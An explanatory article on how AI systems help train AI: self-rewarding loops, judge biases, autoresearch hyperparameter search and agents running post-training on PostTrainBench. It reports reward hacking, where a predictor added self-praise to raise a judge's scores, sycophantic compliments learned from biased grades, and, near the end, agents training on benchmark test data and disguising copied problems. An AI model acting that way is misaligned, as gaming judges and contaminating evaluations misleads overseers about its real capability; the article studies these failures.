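Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the model at the start of the round, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). The number β, which was 0.1 in these runs, controls how far the model drifts. At the start of the round, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the best answer and halves that of the worst, the loss falls to 0.63.

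The loss depends on which answer got the higher grade but not on the margin, so a slight bias in the grades can have a large effect. Suppose half of a model's answers open by complimenting the user, all are otherwise equally good, and a compliment raises the grade by a tenth of a point. If the model writes four answers to each prompt, seven prompts in eight will get both kinds on average. For those prompts, the highest-graded answer has a compliment and the lowest-graded one doesn't. The remaining prompts produce ties, which the program discards. Every pair therefore trains the model to compliment the user, just as it would if a compliment raised the grade by three points.

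### Higher win rates and longer answers

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They also checked how often the model's grades put two answers in the same order as people had. The first iteration had only the initial fine-tuning, so the effect of self-grading begins with the second:

| Iteration | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Average answer length | Agreement with human order (%) |
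|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. GPT-4 is a different model from the one that gave the training grades, but the two may share a bias towards long answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that compares model judges with people, ten of twelve judges favoured the longer answer more than people did on average. A third language model, Claude 2, decided when to stop each training run.

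Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written each one, and preferred later iterations by a growing margin. This is the best evidence that the answers improved, although the sample is small. Scores on several tests with fixed answers fell between the first and third iterations, from 57.5% to 53.1% on the harder part of ARC and from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K. The researchers describe these results as roughly stable and point out that the training prompts were mostly unrelated to such tests.

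*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a version of the method that controls for length. Over four iterations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from about 23% to 35%, while its average answer length stayed between 1,899 and 2,005. Length therefore can't explain the whole gain, but a language model still judged which answers were better.

The model's grading also improved, but mostly before self-training began. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when the researchers added the grading examples, which they had filtered to keep only those whose grades matched human rankings. Two rounds of self-training added three points. The wording of the rubric mattered far more, since the same starting model reached only 26.6% agreement when given a different grading prompt.

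### Preference for a model's own text

A model may also grade its own answers too generously, a bias called self-preference. It is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers often deserve high grades. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore used tasks where a program could establish the truth. Twelve models judged whether answers met specific requirements, such as passing a unit test or containing no commas. The researchers looked only at failures and calculated

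self-preference ratio = share of its own failures a judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, the ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so a judge can be right nearly all the time and still miss many of its own mistakes. On simple instructions like avoiding commas, eleven of the ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above it.

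A high ratio doesn't have to come from favouritism, because a model that misreads a problem may misread it again as a judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and found a third model whose answer was also worse. They then measured how much more often the judge voted for its own bad answer than for the third model's. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval prompts, where a panel of other language models decided which answers were worse:

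| Judge's size (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest judges were close to guessing, which looks like self-preference if the experiment has no control. Larger judges chose their own bad answers less often, but a larger share of those choices was due to self-preference. About half of the earlier findings that the researchers re-examined were no longer statistically significant with the control.

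Writing style may account for some of the remaining bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose constraints for a story from a shared list and then judge one another's selections. The selections contained none of the models' own prose, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made them. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, even when another model had made them. Hiding the author's name would therefore remove one source of bias from a self-rewarding loop, but the model's style and misunderstandings would still be in the text.

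### Reward for self-praise

Training can also teach a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, trains a model to predict how a computer system responds to an agent, such as what a terminal prints after a command. A separate language model scores each prediction from 5 to 25 for qualities such as accuracy and realism. During training, the predictor began to add claims such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. Both changes raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

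The team used three remedies. For some examples, a program checks the prediction and scores it 0 or 25. The judge's instructions require an exact match for content with only one correct form, so praise there earns no points. A program also extracts the predicted output and hides the model's reasoning from the judge.

The team combines the judge's score and the program's check at a ratio of 9 to 1. If these are weights in a single reward, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and praise that raises the judge's score by 2.8 points would offset that. So the other two remedies are important, although the team doesn't report how much each one contributed.

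### Errors that repetition can correct

Yuan and colleagues averaged three grades because a model's grades vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose each grade equals the answer's true quality plus a fixed bias b and a random error with standard deviation s. If the random errors are independent, the average of n grades has

average squared error = b² + s²/n

With a bias of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error is 1.25 for one grade, 0.58 for three and 0.26 for a hundred. Averaging more grades can reduce the random error almost to nothing, but the bias still contributes 0.25.

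Using different judges can reduce the bias if they don't share it. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. If all five judges favour long answers, the panel will too. Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the panel, such as human rankings or a verifier.

The formula assumes that each answer has a true quality that the grades estimate. But judges sometimes disagree about values, such as whether advice on a new job should put ambition or family first. In those cases, repeated grading gives a more precise estimate of what the judge prefers, but it can't show whether other people would or should agree. The average from a larger panel depends on who is on it, so someone has to decide whose preferences count.

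A model's preferences about values can come from its pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and the pretrained models already showed the same pattern.

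The researchers then trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on identical sets of 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs. More pairs narrowed the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. A gap between Qwen and the other two families remained even after 100,000 pairs. In comparison, Yuan and colleagues used about 11,000 pairs over two rounds. The model had labelled those pairs itself, so there is little reason to expect them to correct a preference it already had. The researchers measured mostly one-word answers, so the effect on longer ones is less certain.

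### How training enlarges an imbalance

Post-training can also make a model more one-sided than its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, had different majority answers. They varied the share of training examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100%, then measured

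agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

If 70% of the examples take the first group's side and the trained model's agreement is 0.9, training has increased the imbalance by 20 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found this amplification with all five training sequences they tried, on reworded questions from the training data. On new questions, the preference moved in the same direction but less strongly.

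The amplification remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities, so it can't come only from always choosing the most probable answer, which turns a 70% probability into an answer given every time. It was weakest in training sequences that ended with GRPO and stronger in those that ended with DPO or used only supervised fine-tuning. When the models reasoned before answering, agreement stayed close to the proportions in the data.

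Liu and colleagues also tried to reverse the preferences. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought models back to roughly equal agreement. DPO on balanced data changed them little, and strongly one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing examples. This matters for self-rewarding training, which uses DPO in every round. The experiment took its labels from surveys, whereas a self-rewarding model grades its own answers. If those grades favour one side, each new set of pairs will probably favour it too.

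### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing opinionated examples may not stop a preference from spreading, because a model can pick it up from data that don't mention it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to a related model through apparently unrelated data. For example, a model adjusted to favour owls wrote lists of numbers, and another copy of the original model named owls as its favourite animal more often after training on those lists.

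A simplified calculation shows why it helps if the two models are related. Suppose both start with the same weights, and a small change d gives the first model its trait. The second model then trains to match the first model's output on an unrelated question. Let g be the slopes of that output with respect to the weights. The two outputs differ by about g · d, so a gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the second model's weights in the direction (g · d) × g. The product of this movement with d is

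(g · d) × (g · d) = (g · d)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the weights away from the change that produced the trait, whatever the question is about. The argument holds only for small changes and a shared starting point.

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect between less closely related models. They had Llama models with opposite opinions answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, including GSM8K's school maths problems, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every comparison they report, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'. This happened with Qwen and OLMo models as well as Llama, so a shared starting point isn't always necessary. The effect was weakest for Qwen.

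A filter for opinions would remove nothing from a set of maths solutions, and a verifier would accept them if the answers were right, so developers would have to test the trained model for the trait. The risk is clearest when they train a fresh copy of a model on text from a modified version. In a self-rewarding loop, each round starts from the model that wrote the answers, so the grades change the model more directly than imitation does.

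### Training the judge as well: J-Zero

Chu and colleagues built J-Zero, a recent attempt to extend self-play to open-ended tasks, from a challenger (the proposer), a solver and a judge. They argue that a fixed judge limits progress, because its scores stop being useful once the solver's answers differ in ways the judge can't assess. They therefore retrain the judge in every iteration on pairs of answers. They label each pair by how the system produced the answers, instead of by the judge's scores, to avoid reinforcing the judge's biases.

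In half the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, an answer assembled from parts counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. For a request to plan a week in Paris, the challenger might split the task into transport, hotels, activities and restaurants. The solver handles each part, and the challenger combines the results.

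These labels are assumptions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. Claude agreed with 87.9% of the solver–challenger labels in the first iteration and about 66% later. For combined answers, it agreed with only 21.1% of the labels in the first iteration, because the solver couldn't yet handle the parts reliably, and with 70% to 80% later. The two kinds of pair were equally common, so only about 55% of all labels in the first iteration matched Claude's choices.

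J-Zero still improved through ten iterations, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same tests. The table separates the effect of retraining the judge, with Qwen3-4B-Base as the starting model for the challenger and solver:

| Judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| 8B judge, fixed | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| 8B judge, retrained | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 3B judge, fixed | 52.1 | 19.6 |
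| 3B judge, retrained | 52.6 | 22.3 |

Retraining helped with both judges, but most of the improvement came without it. Both were reward models that other researchers had trained on preference data, so the paper's "zero data" label applies only to the tasks and answers created in the loop. The smaller judge also did better on open-ended tasks, which suggests that the choice of judge matters about as much as retraining it.

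There is some evidence that retraining made the judge less sensitive to style. On RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style. The solver's average score on IFEval, where programs check whether answers follow instructions, also rose from 47.4% to 59.0%.

The largest open-ended gain, from 6.2% to 28.6% on AlpacaEval, is harder to interpret because the grader, Qwen3.6-27B, was from the same family as the model being trained. But on a creative writing test graded by a Gemma model, the score rose from 20.8 to 30.4, so a Qwen grader's bias toward Qwen answers can't explain all of the improvement. When the researchers started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead, the open-ended average rose only from 17.0 to 17.3.

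## Agents that tune training settings: autoresearch

A program can grade a learning rate by training a model with it and measuring the loss on a validation set, so researchers automated the search for good settings long before language models could help. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used a language-model agent to search for better settings by editing the training code. Researchers disagree about whether such agents search better than the older methods, and a lucky run can look like an improvement with either approach.

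### Search without a language model

Random search draws each setting at random within chosen limits. It does not use the results of earlier trials, but it is hard to beat by much when good settings are common. With 60 independent trials, the chance that at least one falls in the best 5% of the search space is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to fit a statistical model, which predicts the score of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries settings that have a good predicted score, or whose predictions are uncertain enough that they might score well. A variant called TPE sorts past trials into good and poor ones, and looks for settings that are common among the good ones and rare among the poor ones. Another, SMAC, makes its predictions with a large set of decision trees.

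CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, draws its trials from a cloud of points around the best region found so far:

new trial = m + σ × z

Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ is the step size, and z is a random draw from a normal distribution with covariance matrix C. After each round of trials, the program moves m towards the better ones and stretches the cloud in directions that have worked. If high learning rates have done well only with large batch sizes, C will change so that later draws tend to raise both together.

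These methods usually fix the settings for a whole training run. In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues introduced population-based training, which changes them during the run. Many models train side by side with different settings. At intervals, the program replaces the weights and settings of weak models with those of strong ones, then randomly raises or lowers the copied settings, for example by 20%. If a high learning rate works best early and a low one later, the population can move from one to the other within a single run. However, the method selects models by their current scores, so it can drop settings that would have led to better scores later.

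### How autoresearch works

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) needs only three main files. One prepares the data and measures the loss, and the agent must leave it alone. Another contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. A person writes the third, which gives the agent its instructions in plain English. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It edits the training code.
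2. The code trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. The agent reads the loss on the validation text.
4. It keeps the edit if the loss has fallen, and otherwise reverts it.

The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is the loss in bits per byte of text, so the agent can change the vocabulary without making the scores incomparable. For example, a loss of 2.77 nats per token equals 4 bits per token (2.77 ÷ ln 2). If the average token is four bytes long, the score is 1 bit per byte.

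The time limit makes very different edits comparable, but it also affects which ones do best. A larger model that would be better after an hour may still be behind after five minutes. Karpathy points out that the best settings also depend on the GPU, so people with different hardware can't compare their results.

In *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026), Kahn distinguishes autoresearch from recursive self-improvement because the agent adjusts a different, much smaller model. SEAL is closer to recursive self-improvement because its model chose the learning rate and number of training passes for copies of itself.

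### What 700 experiments found

In the best-known run, the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 changes that improved training. The public version runs five-minute experiments on one GPU, which allows only 576 in two days, so this run can't have followed it exactly. According to the *Leaderboard* for nanochat, Karpathy's small open training project, the run used a private version and a 12-layer model.

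Karpathy then applied all the changes to a 24-layer model. The leaderboard measures how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on CORE, the average score over 22 evaluations. With the changes, this time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%.

This gain is too large to come from a lucky run. Seven runs of the previous version averaged a CORE score of 0.2571, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Five runs with the new code averaged 0.2690, although they trained on about 8% fewer tokens per parameter. If the new runs vary as much as the old ones, the difference is nearly four times its standard error.

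Some of the changes adjusted settings and others repaired the code, which Karpathy had already tuned himself. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that they fixed a missing multiplier that had made the model's attention too diffuse, embeddings without regularisation, an overly conservative attention window, and several poor optimiser settings.

Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the established practice of automating such searches. According to Kahn, Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. Bayesian optimisation could have found a better weight decay, but it couldn't have added the missing multiplier unless someone had already made it a setting. Karpathy has described a second round that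 cut the time to 1.65 hours. He told the agent to take ideas from a related speed-training project, and some of the changes that worked were new pieces of architecture.

METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, classes the nanochat speed-up as anecdotal evidence about AI's contribution to AI research. The speed-up comes from a single project that didn't compare search methods, so it can't show whether another method would have done as well.

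### Against classical search

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the autoresearch task, which trains a model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes per trial. Each method ran three times with different random seeds, with 24 hours of training time per run. All started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991.

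Most methods could change only 14 settings, including the number of layers, the batch size and four learning rates. A program extracted these from the training script, and the researchers set the limits for each. Two versions of LLAMBO used a language model inside Bayesian optimisation. One agent proposed values for the 14 settings directly, and another edited the code as in autoresearch. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best scores from the three runs. Lower scores are better.

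| Method | Can change | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | Settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | Settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-0.8B | Settings | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 | 13 |
| TPE | Settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5 |
| SMAC | Settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36 |
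| CMA-ES | Settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12 |
| LLAMBO, version from its paper | Settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48 |
| Random search | Settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56 |
| LLAMBO, version from a software library | Settings | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1 |

When every method searched the same 14 settings, the classical methods clearly performed best. The language-model agent made only tiny changes from its starting point, so it rarely ran out of memory but hardly improved. LLAMBO, which also uses a language model, tried a wide range of settings but ran out of memory about as often as random search, even though it could see which earlier trials had failed. The classical methods TPE and CMA-ES keep a numerical summary of past trials and learned to avoid settings that fail.

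Editing the code narrowed the gap, but only with capable models. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model made no progress this way, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote code that failed in about nine trials out of ten. With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent took about four times as long as the classical methods to reach a similar score. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 does not close the gap, but it trailed TPE by only 0.0002, a tenth of the variation between runs, so the two were effectively equal. The agents also had no web search or other tools, which Karpathy considers part of an agent's advantage. But the 24 hours excluded the time the language models took to respond, which favored the agents.

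Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30% of the trials, the language model receives the proposal, CMA-ES's current mean (m), step size (σ) and covariance matrix (C), the five best trials and the 20 most recent ones. It can then propose different settings, and nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from the result of every trial, including those where the language model chose the settings.

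In one trial, CMA-ES suggested a batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory. It also raised one of the learning rates, and the trial set a new best score for that run. Over the whole run, though, the language model's proposals set new bests slightly less often than those of CMA-ES (6 in 88 trials, compared with 18 in 187). They may still have helped CMA-ES by giving it results from new regions of the search space.

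With either Qwen model, Centaur's lead over TPE is far smaller than the variation between runs. With Opus 4.6, the lead is 0.0029, about twice its standard error, which is encouraging for three runs but not conclusive. The score also depends on the share of trials given to the language model. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of them, the score was 0.9902, barely better than with the starting settings. When the smallest Qwen model controlled 10%, the score was 0.9744, close to the result with Opus at 30%. Each of these two scores comes from only two runs. Replacing the language model's proposals with random changes of similar size would show how much its knowledge contributes.

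### The advantage of a good starting point

A language model may seem to know good settings from the first trial. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, tested this claim on eight classification tasks with tabular data, such as predicting which customers will leave a company. Each method had to choose a type of model and its settings. The table gives the best accuracy so far in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest:

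| Method | 1 trial (%) | 3 (%) | 5 (%) | 12 (%) | 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 83.7 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| TPE | 86.7 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process | 86.3 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| Language model (Claude Haiku) | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.1 | – |

The language model led by at least two points after one trial, but it hadn't chosen the settings for that trial. The researchers had started its search from a fixed default configuration, as the developers of similar systems also did. When they gave random search the same default, the language model led by only 0.20 points after two trials and was 0.37 points behind after twelve. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every method from the same settings.

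Over its twelve trials, the language model made a small gain of 0.40 points over the default in cross-validation on the data that guided the search. The gain didn't carry over to held-out test data, where the model did 0.01 points worse than the default.

Classical search did better on the test data mainly because of one task, recognising vehicles from their outlines. Random search reached 82.4% there, while Claude Haiku stayed near the default at 73.3%. On the other seven tasks, the language model and TPE were statistically indistinguishable. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, reached 82.0% on the vehicle task, but GPT-5-chat did not. These tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether stronger models search better. They also use small classifiers, which are very different from a language model in training.

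### Learning from cheap runs

Both comparisons allowed at least a dozen trials, but training a large language model just once may take hundreds of GPU hours. Developers therefore tune settings on small models and try to predict which settings will suit a large one. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to make these predictions. The agent receives the best results from runs that used less compute, then has between one and five attempts to configure a run that uses more. Its four tasks are choosing a model's architecture, pretraining settings, GRPO settings, and mixture of training data.

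Unlike in autoresearch, the agent's own weights change. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on examples of successful searches, then applied GRPO with a reward for proposing good settings at every attempt. They measured success by regret:

regret = (best score − score found) ÷ (best score − worst score)

If the best possible accuracy is 80%, the worst is 60% and the agent finds settings that give 78%, the regret is 0.1. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model had an average regret of 0.247. Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 0.144, reinforcement learning alone to 0.190, and both together to 0.035. The trained agents also beat GPT-5 and other large models that relied on prompts.

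In one example, the agents chose a learning rate for a model of 536 million parameters. The untrained agent chose 0.0055, the highest available. The trained agent chose 0.00195 and did slightly better. It had seen that the best rate was 0.00195 at 268 million parameters and 0.00069 at 429 million. It reasoned that the new rate should lie between them, a little higher because the run had more data. But the new model was larger than both, so the trend with size suggests a rate below 0.00069. Although the trained agent chose better, its explanation is weak evidence that it had learned a general principle.

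Small training runs can also be misleading. In one test, the agent trained only on runs whose best settings were the worst ones at the larger scale, and its results got worse. The results recovered when the researchers added less misleading runs. The whole evaluation used a table of finished experiments, so the agent never launched a training run. Guo and colleagues estimate a 3.6-fold saving in GPU hours over 30 tasks, but they extrapolated this from fewer tasks.

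### Luck among many trials

All these searches keep the trials with the best scores, and some of those scores are good partly by luck. Suppose an agent tests 700 changes that have no effect, and the scores differ only because training is slightly random. Chance differences of this kind often follow a normal distribution. About one score in a thousand (0.097%) then lies more than 3.1 standard deviations on the better side of the average. The probability that at least one of the 700 does so is

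1 − (1 − 0.00097)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49

If an agent tests 700 useless changes, the expected best score is about 3.1 standard deviations better than average. If identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.0003 bits per byte, the best change will appear to improve the model by about 0.0009. This is selection error, and the expected improvement when that change is run again is zero.

Autoresearch keeps every change that beats the current record, so it can collect several lucky ones. If no change has any effect, the first one still has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score. The next has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and so on. Over 700 trials, the expected number of useless changes that the agent keeps is

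1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, describes an early chart of autoresearch's progress that had 15 kept changes in 83 experiments. Chance alone would give about 4, so most of them were probably real improvements. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a commenter noticed that the last kept change switched the random seed from 42 to 137. A new seed may give a luckier run, but it doesn't improve the training method.

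The noise between repeated runs probably has a standard deviation of a few ten-thousandths, judging from Ferreira's experiment. The agent limited to 14 settings stayed close to its starting point for nearly 300 trials, and its best score was only about 0.0006 better. If the standard deviation were 0.001, luck alone could have produced a gain of almost 0.003. The noise could be larger than estimated if nearly all of the agent's proposals did harm. In one overnight session, an agent working for Karpathy lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Luck can't explain a gain of 0.028, but it could explain some of the smallest steps within it. adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session did not reappear in the next.

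The most direct remedy is to repeat promising trials with new seeds, because averaging the scores reduces their random error. Repeating only the best 20 changes five times each, rather than all 700, takes 100 runs, or about eight hours at autoresearch's speed. The new average should leave out the score that led to the selection. If a useless change scored 3.1 standard deviations better by luck, averaging that score with four new ones that showed no gain on average would still give a false gain of about 0.6 standard deviations.

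Checking whether a long search has fitted the validation text requires a fresh test set, because retraining with new seeds won't show it. The test set won't reveal a lucky training run, because the model from that run may really be better on new text, even though training again with the same settings won't reproduce the improvement.

Testing the changes on a larger model requires new training runs, so luck from the original trials doesn't carry over. It also catches changes that help only small models or short runs. For example, nanochat's default batch of about half a million tokens worked well for a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with about a million.

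The public version of autoresearch tests each change in a single run, always on the same validation text. The 11% result has better support because Karpathy tested the combined changes on a larger model and repeated that test five times. He didn't use a fresh test set, though. CORE differs from the loss the agent was trying to lower, but nanochat had used it to judge records since January.

The final test also covered all 20 changes together, so a few of them could be useless. To find them, Karpathy could remove each change in turn and train the larger model five times without it. At 1.8 hours a run, that would take 180 hours on eight GPUs.

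## Agents that run the whole of post-training: PostTrainBench

Autoresearch gives an agent working code to improve and a fixed dataset. An agent that runs the whole of post-training also has to find data, choose a training method and decide which model to submit. *POSTTRAINBENCH* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current agents do this on their own.

### Ten hours and one GPU

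Each run pairs one of four pretrained models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with one of seven benchmarks. The agent gets the model, one H100 GPU, internet access, ten hours and a script that scores a model on the benchmark. It gets no training code, data or settings. It must not train on the benchmark's test data, change the scoring script or fine-tune any model other than the one it received. Most agents worked inside a program from their own developer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

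In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B for HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a Python function matching a description:

1. The agent tested the untrained model on 20 problems, and it solved none.
2. The agent searched the web for programming exercises and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. The script dropped exercises that defined a function with the same name as one in the benchmark.
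3. It started two passes over 203,178 examples. This would have taken almost 15 hours, and the run timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes.
4. It cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained for one pass. The new model wouldn't load until the agent copied a missing file from the original, and then it solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
5. It trained again, with two passes over 30,000 examples, and submitted a model that scored 37.3%.

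The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's own model. Starting a 15-hour job with a 10-hour budget was a serious mistake, but the agent could notice it and recover. A poor choice of exercises would have been harder to notice, because a score of 37.3% doesn't show what better data would have achieved.

The agents could use any method, but all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried GRPO, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings in successive versions of one script.

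### Scores against the official models

The overall score is a weighted average over the seven benchmarks, with each weight proportional to

1 ÷ (official model's score − untrained model's score)

The official model is the base model as post-trained by its own developer. Official models score 27.5 points higher than base models on AIME, a test of competition math problems, and 83.5 points higher on BFCL, which tests function calling (writing a correct request to another program). One point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as one on BFCL.

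The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the official models scored 51.1%. The starting score is low partly because the untrained models often gave answers in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the same untrained models averaged 18.1%. The agent's lead over that score comes entirely from function calling, and on the other six benchmarks combined, the prompted models did slightly better. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the agent's models averaged 25.5%, about what guessing would score.

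Models trained by agents did beat official models on a few narrow tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but it was training for that one test while Google was building a general assistant. The same agent also used BFCL's test data to train three of the four base models, so its BFCL results call for some caution. On GPQA, an agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%, but the gap is about nine questions out of 448 and could be chance.

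Scores have risen quickly since. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system in which several agents plan, run and analyse experiments, and compares it with general-purpose agents on the same benchmark. The table gives averages over the four base models, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
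| GPQA | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

TrainExplorer's developers ran their system with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and took the score for GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, from PostTrainBench's public results. The 2.8-point lead therefore comes from comparing different models in runs by different groups. Comparing TrainExplorer with Claude Code, which scored 31.7 using the same GLM-5.2 model, is a better measure of what TrainExplorer adds.

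TrainExplorer first draws up possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers. Each experiment then changes only one part of the pipeline, so a change in the score has one likely cause. In tests with the smallest base model, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the planning stage, and to 34.2 when experiments could change several parts at once.

At the end of a search, *TrainExplorer* submits the model with the highest score. Three repeat evaluations then reduce the effect of chance on that score, but they use the same benchmark, so the error from picking the best of many trials can remain. PostTrainBench has a similar weakness even when every agent follows the rules. Agents are allowed to test their models on the benchmark as often as they like, so it is not strictly a held-out evaluation.

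### Training on the test

Many agents broke the rules. Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of contamination among five agents in one set of runs. Some agents loaded the benchmark's questions directly as training data. Others copied questions into examples that they labelled synthetic, or used datasets that already contained problems derived from the benchmark. Opus 4.6 once copied problems and changed only the function names.

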